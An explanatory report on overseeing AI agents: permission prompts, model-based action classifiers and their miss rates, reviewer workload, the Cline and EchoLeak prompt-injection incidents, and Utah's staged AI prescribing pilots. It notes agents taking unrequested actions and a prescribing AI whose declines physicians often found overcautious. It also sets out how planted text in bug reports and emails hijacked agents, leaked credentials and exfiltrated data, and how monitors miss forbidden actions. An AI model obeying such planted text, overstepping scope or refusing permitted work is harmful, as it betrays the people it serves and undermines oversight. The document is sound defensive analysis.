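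Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that shows what a command has done. It lets the command run but holds its changes to files in a temporary layer until the user accepts or discards them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent detected and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. YoloFS prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. It covers only files on the user's machine, so it could not have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

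### Rules that users write in advance

Letting people set rules before the agent starts can also reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two alternatives. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

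One group of participants approved or refused each action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in the last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approval of each action | Model checks first | Rules set by the user |
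|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action. Yan's data cannot explain the difference. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, although all three groups reported a high sense of control.

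An unrequested action can be harmless. In the group that decided on each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Participants had no real money or data at stake. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the original sample gave similar results. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group did reliably worse than the group that decided on each action, but not reliably worse than the group with a model.

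The group with a model shows that people can make poor decisions even when the actions are sorted well. The model referred every unrequested action to a person, and these actions made up seven of the ten prompts, but participants still approved 46% of them.

### Letting a model check first

The main argument for using a model to review actions is that its performance does not decline over a long session. In Anthropic's experiment, the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, however long the session had lasted. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so combining their decisions with the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

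Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because another model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have used it for different work.

How often the classifier misses harmful actions depends heavily on the test. The first two rows below come from Anthropic's earlier post and the next two from its August 2026 figures. The last two come from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an independent test published in November.

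| Actions tested on Claude Code's classifier | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which an agent overstepped, from employees' sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company | Not given | 7% |
| Actions outside the intended scope of a vague request | 24 | 54% |
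| The same actions, with the scope stated | 24 | 8% |

The 7% figure was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks. Anthropic warns that this figure does not describe ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The 54% figure does not either, because Yang and colleagues used a benchmark that deliberately leaves the limits of each task unclear.

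Yang and colleagues also tested the checkers in two other tools. Codex's checker approved 93% of the actions outside the intended scope, and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three checkers could tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.

The checkers usually missed forbidden actions because they lacked information. A user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger models did not consistently help. When the researchers added a sentence stating the scope, the miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex, and the checkers blocked fewer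 permitted actions. The agents also proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs with the scope stated. But the researchers took these sentences from the answer key, and real users would leave some limits out.

This supports part of the case against relying on a model to check an agent's actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that users' requests are often vague and that no model can supply information only the user has. It also warns that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that checks it. A fixed rule, such as one that lets the agent read files only in the project folder, has neither weakness.

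Anthropic tries to reduce the risk of manipulation by hiding the agent's explanations and the results of its commands from the classifier. The agent then cannot argue for a bad action, and hostile text in a file does not reach the classifier directly. But the classifier may not know what an action affects. For example, a command to cancel job 4182 does not show who owns the job. Yang and colleagues tested this across several models with the scope stated. The models missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations without the results of earlier commands, and 4% with them.

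A model can misjudge an action even when it has the right information. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Codex's checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised and still approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged their effects to be small or reversible.

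Wang and colleagues also appeal to industry practice. Of the 21 products they had examined by April 2026, 15 asked users to approve actions and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made auto mode a default.

The evidence favours review by a model over the quick, habitual approval that most prompts receive, but it does not show that a model is better than a careful reviewer who knows the system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. People may also contribute more by stating a task's limits at the start than by judging every step, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they begin. But setting limits can be difficult, and most of Yan's participants put off the decision when they had the chance to set one.

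### How much one person can review

The effect of sorting on a reviewer's workload is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose that a company's agents make 1,200 requests a day and one person reviews them all, spending 20 seconds on each:

1,200 × 20 seconds = 24,000 seconds ≈ 6.7 hours

If 1 request in 500 is harmful, the reviewer sees 2.4 harmful requests on an average day. A reviewer who catches 60% of them lets about one through each day. That catch rate is close to the 59.6% in Yan's study, where participants made only 18 decisions and unrequested actions were common. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, about two a day would get through.

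If a model sends only the riskiest 5% of requests to the reviewer and allows the rest, the reviewer has 60 requests a day, which take 20 minutes at the old pace. Even if the model finds every harmful request, one harmful action a day still gets through if the reviewer still catches only 60%, so sorting saves more than six hours of review a day without making the company safer.

Safety improves only if the reviewer uses some of the saved time to check better. Two minutes per request would take two hours a day. Suppose that this raises the catch rate to 90%. If *s* is the share of harmful requests that the model sends to the reviewer, and *c* is the share of those that the reviewer catches, the number that get through each day is:

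2.4 × (1 − *s* × *c*)

| Arrangement | Review time per day | Harmful actions let through per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees everything and catches 60% | 6.7 hours | 0.96 |
| Model finds all harmful requests, reviewer catches 60% | 20 minutes | 0.96 |
| Model finds all harmful requests, reviewer catches 90% | 2 hours | 0.24 |
| Model finds 80% of harmful requests, reviewer catches 90% | 2 hours | 0.67 |
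| Model finds 46% of harmful requests, reviewer catches 90% | 2 hours | 1.41 |

The last row uses the share that Claude Code's checker caught when requests were vague. At that rate, the company would be worse off than if the reviewer had rushed through everything. If the reviewer catches 90%, the model must find more than two-thirds of the harmful requests for sorting to improve on the original arrangement.

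Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, even though it involves more human oversight. Each referral uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer would have caught 60% of the harmful requests that the model overlooks. That may be too high, since Anthropic's testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that its classifier allowed. If people and models tend to miss the same actions, the company loses less by not showing those requests to a person.

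The company cannot judge how well the model sorts requests by looking only at the 60 the reviewer sees, so someone also has to check a sample of the other 1,140. If the model finds 80% of the harmful requests, about one in 2,400 of the unreviewed ones is harmful. A random sample of 57 a day would include a harmful request about once every six weeks, and the person checking would still have to recognise it.

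## Agents started by messages from strangers: the Cline and Microsoft 365 Copilot cases

Some agents start when they receive a message that anyone can send, such as an email, a customer enquiry or a bug report. The sender then controls when the agent runs and part of what it reads, while the agent works with the access its owner gave it. In February 2026 an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding tool, probably after using a bug report to take control of the agent that sorted such reports. A year earlier, researchers had found that an outsider could steal a company's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email.

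Both cases involve prompt injection, which means planting text that an AI model will read and mistake for instructions. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) explains that the attacker need not be the model's user. The planted text can arrive in an email, a web page or a shared document that the model processes for someone else, and it may be invisible to people.

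Older software has a related weakness, where text typed into a form runs as a command. Developers can usually prevent this by accepting only input in a strict format. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, their study of the Copilot flaw, that ordinary language has no such format. A genuine bug report may even contain instructions, such as the steps to reproduce the bug.

### The unauthorised Cline release

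Cline's code is public, and anyone with a GitHub account can report a problem with it. In December 2025 the developers set up a trigger that started Anthropic's Claude whenever a new report arrived, so that the agent could investigate the report and give a first response. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the agent, and it could run shell commands.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness within days and later described it in *Clinejection* (2026). Michael Bargury investigated the attack with the help of an AI tool and published the results as *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Together with Cline's account, they give the following sequence:

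| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline connects the agent to incoming reports |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately, through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach someone at Cline |
| 28 January | An unknown account files a report containing a prompt injection |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
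| 9 February | Khan publishes the weakness, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working publishing credentials, and Khan alerts Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 with a credential that Cline had missed |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version |

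The unauthorised release appeared on npm, a public registry from which developers install software. It contained Cline's program, unchanged, plus one line that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, but the people installing Cline had not asked for it.

StepSecurity, a company that monitors software releases, flagged the new version 14 minutes after it appeared. The version came from an ordinary user account and lacked the proof of origin carried by Cline's earlier releases, which had come from an automated build system. StepSecurity's report, Likhith (2026), *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. The number of people affected is unknown, because one person can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) reproduces an estimate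 of around 90,000 downloads a week, which averages about 4,300 in eight hours. The bad release therefore probably spread at Cline's normal rate until the developers replaced it.

Cline described OpenClaw as harmless and said nobody had accessed user data. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous because it keeps running in the background with broad access to the computer and an older version had a critical flaw. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rated the overall impact as low. The harm was limited mainly because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw. The same credential could have delivered malware to everyone who installed Cline that morning.

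### From a bug report to the publishing credentials

Cline had given the agent permission to read the code and write to the issue tracker, where people discuss bugs, but not to change the code or publish a release. But the agent's job shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later work, with the nightly job that published test versions of Cline. The nightly job held publishing credentials. Anyone who controlled the agent could tamper with files in the cache and wait for the nightly job to use them.

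The credentials for test versions also worked for the main product, because Cline published both under the same package name. Cline told Khan that its maintainers had to approve production releases. With the stolen credential, the attacker could publish directly to npm without that approval, much as the PocketOS agent bypassed the safeguards on Railway's dashboard.

The evidence that the attacker got in through the agent is strong but indirect. Khan saw signs of tampering in the nightly jobs and presumed the attacker had used the agent to get in. Bargury found the deleted bug report in a public archive and dated it to 12 days before Khan's article. The report's text resembled tests Khan had run on a public copy of Cline's code, so the attacker had probably found them there. The archive does not record the theft of the credential.

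Khan first reported the problem to Cline 27 days before the attack. Once the company acted, it removed the agent in half an hour. It could therefore stop the agent quickly, but it had no reliable way to get a warning to someone who would do so. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

The stolen credential still worked after the agent was removed, because Cline deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its credentials. Staff then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. Cline now checks the credential directly after revoking it.

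### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. It answers employees' questions using emails and files they have permission to read. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw they named EchoLeak. An attacker could email an employee instructions for Copilot, and the employee did not have to open the email. Copilot could then gather confidential information and include it in an answer in a form that the employee's app automatically sent to an outside server.

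Accounts differ on what started the attack. Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss, told Fortune that Copilot scanned emails in the background (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). But SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* and Reddy and Gujral describe an attack that began when the employee asked Copilot about a subject mentioned in the email. In that version, the employee started Copilot and was present throughout, but could not oversee what it did because its answer did not mention the stranger's email and the employee did not know Copilot had read it.

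Microsoft used one filter to detect planted instructions and another to remove outside links from answers, and it allowed the app to load content only from approved sites. The researchers, who had spent about three months studying how Copilot worked, got past all three defences. The site restriction failed because one of the approved sites was a Microsoft service that could pass the data on to an outside server.

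Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and completed the fix before Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss said five months was a very long time for such a fix, and that part of the delay came from explaining a new kind of flaw to the right teams. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said the flaw had affected no customers.

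Customers could do little about the flaw because they had not heard of it. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* notes that organisations could set Copilot to ignore outside emails, but that the default settings had probably left most organisations exposed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database. In a 2026 advisory, Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw that could have let outsiders obtain information, and said it had already fixed that flaw.

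### Attacks since then

Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a flaw in GitHub's own service for running agents, which Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. If an agent could read all of an organisation's projects, a stranger could file a report on a public project and cause the agent to post data from a private one. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no confirmed use of the flaw outside the researchers' demonstration. The flaw was one of several disclosed that month, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in different ways within ten days.

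Criminals are also developing tools for this technique, according to Underhill (2026) in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Trent (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* that in October 2026 the company Sublime Security observed fake invoices for about $88,000 that contained hidden instructions for email-reading agents. Most went to financial controllers. A fraudster could use the same method on the furniture maker's inbox agent.

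### What the defences cost

Microsoft divides defences into those that make an attack less likely to succeed and those that rule out a particular attack by design. Filters belong to the first group. They let the agent keep all its abilities, but an open trigger gives attackers many chances to get past them. Suppose a filter misses 1% of planted instructions. If an attacker sends 100 messages and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

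1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are not independent. Resending a message the filter recognises achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better than 63% chance of success. The account that attacked Cline opened and closed several more reports over the next three days.

Microsoft does not give success rates for its filters, and in 2025 it described guaranteed detection of planted instructions as an unsolved research problem. Tests on systems without effective protection give some idea of how often agents obey such instructions. Khan reports that Claude Opus 4.5 followed them in every test on the copy of Cline's project. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that researchers also succeeded every time in repeated tests of an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent through a connected Gmail account. The data left from the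 agent's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing.

Cline could have required one of its developers to read each report before starting the agent. Attackers would then have had no control over when the agent ran, and repeated attempts would have been easier to notice. But replies would have been slower, and developers would have had to do some of the work they wanted to automate. The protection would also have been incomplete, because the agent would still have received the stranger's text whenever a developer started it on a stranger's report. Copilot could similarly ignore outside emails, but then it could not use what customers and suppliers have written.

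One way to separate reading from acting is to give the model no tools. It could read each report and choose a label from a fixed list, which ordinary software would then apply. A planted instruction could cause a wrong label but could not run a command. However, the model could no longer run code to investigate a bug. Cline accepted this limitation after the attack when it removed its agents and said that any replacement would have read-only access and no shell.

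An easier option is to mark outside text and tell the model not to obey any instructions in it. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique does this, but Microsoft classes it as a defence that only reduces the odds of a successful attack, because the model may still obey. Read-only access to private projects would not have prevented the GitHub leak either, because the agents could still publish what they read.

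**Short-lived access.** The credential stolen from Cline still worked two weeks after the suspicious failures in the nightly jobs. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm credentials. Its build system now authenticates for each release, so an attacker would have to act while a release job was running. To make that harder, Cline also stopped its release jobs from using the shared cache. Khan estimates that this adds a few minutes to each build. Replacing permanent credentials also takes work, and a fault in the build system can then delay an urgent release.

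**Approval before publishing or sending.** In its guidance for organisations, Microsoft calls human review of risky actions the last line of defence. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. People who see too many approval requests approve many bad ones, but releases are much rarer than shell commands. Cline published 41 versions on npm in the seven weeks to 9 February, fewer than one a day. A reviewer comparing version 2.3.0 with the previous release would have found only a new version number and the line that installed OpenClaw.

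If nightly releases needed approval, someone would have to be available every night, or the releases would have to wait until morning. Approval also works only if the registry refuses unapproved releases. An approval step for outgoing emails would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left while the app was displaying an answer.

### Reviewing a trigger before connecting it

When a stranger's report started Cline's agent, nobody at Cline judged whether it should run. The developers had already decided, on 21 December, to let every future report start it. A review before that date would have been the last step certain to involve a person.

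In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison warns against combining three features that such a review could check for: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three, and removing any one would have prevented the leak.

Cline's agent might have passed this test. The code it read was already public, and according to Khan, the only secret it could directly reach was its Claude API key. The greater danger came from a neighboring job. A reviewer therefore also has to ask what the agent can change and which other systems use the result.

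| Question for the reviewer | Cline's agent | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write text that the agent reads? | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone who can email an employee |
| Who decides when it runs? | The person who files the report | The employee who asks a question |
| What can it reach? | Public code, the issue tracker and a cache shared with the release job | The emails and files the employee can read |
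| How could it cause harm outside its task? | By changing files that the release job uses | By putting private data in an answer that the app sends out |

The answers can change after the review. In November 2025 GitHub changed how it cleared old files from the cache, which Khan says made tampering much easier. Cline connected its agent a month later, but an organisation that had reviewed a similar agent in October would have had to review it again. Reviewing every small automation this closely would take a lot of time, so it makes sense to start with those that outsiders can trigger.

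A reviewer may not know how a shared cache works, and Khan notes that developers often misunderstand this one. A test can reveal some of what a checklist misses. Khan confirmed the weakness by sending hostile reports to the agent in a copy of the project, and the developers could have done the same before connecting the agent to the real one. Even if the agent had refused every time, they would still have needed the other limits, because a stranger could try wording they had not thought of.

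## Utah's AI prescriptions: reducing human review in stages

Utah has exempted several companies from state rules so that their AI systems can help treat patients. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and since 5 October 2026 Nolla Health's AI has issued new prescriptions for acne. In both pilots, physicians at first check every prescription before it goes out. If the results are good enough, the AI then prescribes directly and physicians review every decision afterwards. Later, they review only a sample.

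According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each exemption covers a single company and a defined set of tasks for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. The state uses the results to decide whether to change its rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law also technically bars AI programs from handling prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

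### From the patient to the pharmacy

Doctronic's process appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the label on their current medicine.
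2. The software matches the name on the label to the patient and reads the drug and dose. It then searches Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, a physician takes over.
3. A chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses.
4. The AI applies clinical guidelines. It either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician.
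5. The software sends an approved renewal to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

A patient's request triggers a prescription that goes to the pharmacy. Once the pilot passes its first stage, no clinician has to start or approve that prescription.

Nolla delegates more to its AI, which also assesses the patient's condition. Adults pay $4.99 a month, complete a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 15 minutes they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Patients with severe acne go to a human doctor, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. The app checks on patients weekly and refers those who are not improving to a clinician.

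### The stages and their thresholds

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, over at least four weeks |
| Review of every case after action | The next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly, over at least eight weeks |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or referral |
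| Conditions for advancing | Benchmarks and the state's approval | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval |

Because of its minimum periods, Nolla cannot move to sampling before 28 December 2026. Accounts differ on whether the second stage ends at 500 patients in total or covers another 500.

The state has since tightened Doctronic's first threshold. The original 250 patients could have been spread across about 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug. Now each group of medicines moves to the next stage separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. A rarely used drug can still advance based on results for other drugs in its group. For example, if the groups follow the classes in Doctronic's drug list, aspirin and the blood thinner apixaban would advance together.

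Doctronic's agreement lists the benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores for them. In *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that physicians would check 10% of cases in the second stage. For 1,000 patients with one renewal each, that would mean 100 reviews instead of the 1,000 required by the agreement.

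### Doctronic's first results

Fierce Healthcare also reported the results of the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

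The second review covered only the renewals that the first physician had questioned, so it could only raise the agreement rate. It couldn't catch renewals that the first physician had wrongly approved. An agreement rate of 91% would miss Nolla's 95% target, but 97% would meet it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

Both rates are below the figure the state gave at the launch, when a spokesperson said the AI's recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). That figure probably came from a study by Doctronic's founders and colleagues, which compared treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations. The lower rates show why the state needed to test the AI on renewals. They don't show that the AI became worse, because urgent-care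 consultations are a different task.

The AI declined to renew the prescription in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, calls this caution good and the risk in most disagreements mild. By April 2026 the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to News From The States, but outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate manipulation by users.

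### Drug limits and liability

Neither company's AI may prescribe controlled substances, which are legally restricted, often because people can misuse them. This reduces the incentive to deceive the chatbot. Doctronic also excluded all injectable drugs, but its list still includes drugs for which a mistake could be serious, such as blood thinners and antidepressants. Since the launch, the state has removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, listed as an ingredient in a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Nolla's AI may prescribe only acne treatments applied to the skin.

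Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and the companies must either have insurance that covers harm from the AI or be able to pay claims themselves. Patients can still sue. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

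The named physician's position is less clear. The state says in its published answers that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several conduct rules against physicians who only lend their names to the AI's renewals and have no direct contact with the patient. A physician's name on a prescription therefore does not mean that the physician examined the case, or that the state could discipline them for failing to.

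### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that physicians check *n* prescriptions and find no errors. If each prescription has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The bound is 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. A system that gets 3% of prescriptions wrong has about a one in 20 chance of getting through its first 100 without an error.

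Nolla can advance even if physicians disagree with five of its first 100 prescriptions, which would put the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 10%. The 3/*n* rule fits its other target better, because that target allows no serious adverse events. But 100 patients without such an event cannot rule out a rate of 3%, which would be very high for acne treatment.

Rare harms can easily go undetected in the first stages. If a treatment seriously harms one patient in 2,000, there is a 78% chance that none of the first 500 patients will be harmed. About ten in 20,000 would be. Nolla would need about 30,000 patients without a serious event to bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000. Utah limits this problem by starting with drugs that seldom cause severe harm, which protects patients better than a few hundred extra reviews would.

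The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of 6%, and finding none in 500 is compatible with 1.2%. Nolla's use of two physicians helps, but both may miss the same thing if they rely on the same photographs and questionnaire. Doctronic's reviewers likewise judged renewals from the information the AI had gathered, so a renewal could look correct to them if the patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the chatbot did not find out.

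Later patients may also differ from the first ones. If only five of Nolla's first 100 patients have dark skin, there are only five cases to show whether the system works for such patients. The 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for so few cases, and the exact bound is 45%. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The current pilot accepts only adults, so it cannot show how well the AI would treat younger patients. Fadul also points to more than 10,000 cases that the company tested beforehand. Those tests could reveal many faults, but they are useful only if the cases resemble those of the people who will use the app.

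Sampling makes later problems harder to find. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them contain the same error. A random 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including at least one. Reviewing every reported side effect improves the odds of finding an error, but only if patients notice it.

### When to restore earlier checks

In its published answers, the state explains that a system that misses a benchmark cannot advance, but not what would send it back to an earlier stage. The Doctronic agreement lets the state demand a corrective plan, amend the safety protocol or end the pilot at any time, but it also has no rule for moving a system back. Without such a rule, officials would have to decide how to respond while patients were already relying on the service.

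A new version of the AI should be one reason to return to an earlier stage of review. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines after physicians found it overcautious. If the AI approved all the requests that physicians thought it had wrongly declined, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. The tested version would have declined roughly one in nine of those approvals. Those cases are probably harder than average, and the tuned system might also approve some requests that it should decline.

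Doctronic would not have to repeat the whole first stage after every small update. The company logs each decision, so it could run the new version on old cases and have physicians examine every decision that changed. But old cases contain only the answers to the old version's questions. If the new version asks about side effects differently, patients may answer differently, and physicians would need to approve some new cases before the prescriptions go out.

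When a company adds drugs, the state could require advance approval for those drugs alone. Doctronic's switch to separate drug groups makes this easier, provided that a new drug is not credited with its group's record. Expanding to younger patients would also justify starting at the first stage for those patients.

A rise in complaints is harder to interpret, because some variation is chance. Suppose the company normally receives two complaints a month about wrong prescriptions. If complaints are independent, six or more would arrive by chance in only about one month in 60. The state could decide in advance to restore approval before action after six complaints in a month, until someone finds the cause. It would have to raise that number as the service grew, and a single severe injury should be enough to restore approval.

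### When one incident makes another likelier

The 3/*n* rule and the complaint threshold both assume independent events. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model an AI agent for which one incident raises the risk of more, because later steps can reuse an early mistake. The model has two modes: in one a person directs the work with AI assistance, and in the other the AI works alone. Its main formula gives the rate at which incidents occur:

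λᵢ(t) = μᵢ(e) + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s, e)

Here λᵢ(t) is the rate of incidents of type *i* at time *t*, and μᵢ is what the rate would be without any earlier incidents. The sum covers all past incidents. Each one, of type *j* at time *s*, adds an amount φᵢⱼ that shrinks over time. The checking effort is *e*, which the researchers assume weakens the effect of past incidents. They distinguish two types of incident, false beliefs about the task and invalid actions, and either can lead to the other.

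For example, suppose that the baseline is 0.2 incidents a day and each incident initially adds 0.3, an effect that halves every two days. If one incident has just happened and another happened two days ago, the rate is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.65 a day. After another week without incidents, it falls to about 0.24. A person should take control when the harm this is likely to prevent outweighs their time and the model's penalty for a handover, and return control when the risk has fallen far enough. The penalty discourages switching back and forth after every minor incident.

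On two sets of records from coding agents and other agents doing multi-step tasks, models that used the history of incidents predicted later ones better than models that ignored it. One test covered only 52 incidents, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. They tested their method for deciding when to switch between the person and the AI only in simulations, where it did better than leaving either in charge throughout.

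Prescribing differs from coding because each patient has a separate conversation, so a mistake with one patient need not cause a mistake with the next. Errors can still cluster if they share a cause, such as a faulty update or an outdated guideline, and in that case a first incident is a reason to look for others. Since a week without errors would not remove the cause, the state should restore the AI's authority only after someone has found and fixed the fault.

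The model also assumes the supervisor learns of incidents immediately. In Nolla's second stage, a physician may not see a prescription for a week, and a patient may take longer to report a side effect. Yan and colleagues note that such delays could let incidents accumulate and make sustained supervision more valuable.

### The physicians' objections and the case for access

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), issued the next day, reports that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. This was a good answer for the first stage, but it did not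 address what would happen once that review ended.

A contributor to Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's AI cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes concerns about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose health can change quickly. The researchers also asked whether the FDA should review the system as a medical device. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". Sunil reports that Bressman and other experts do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing but want standards comparable to those for doctors.

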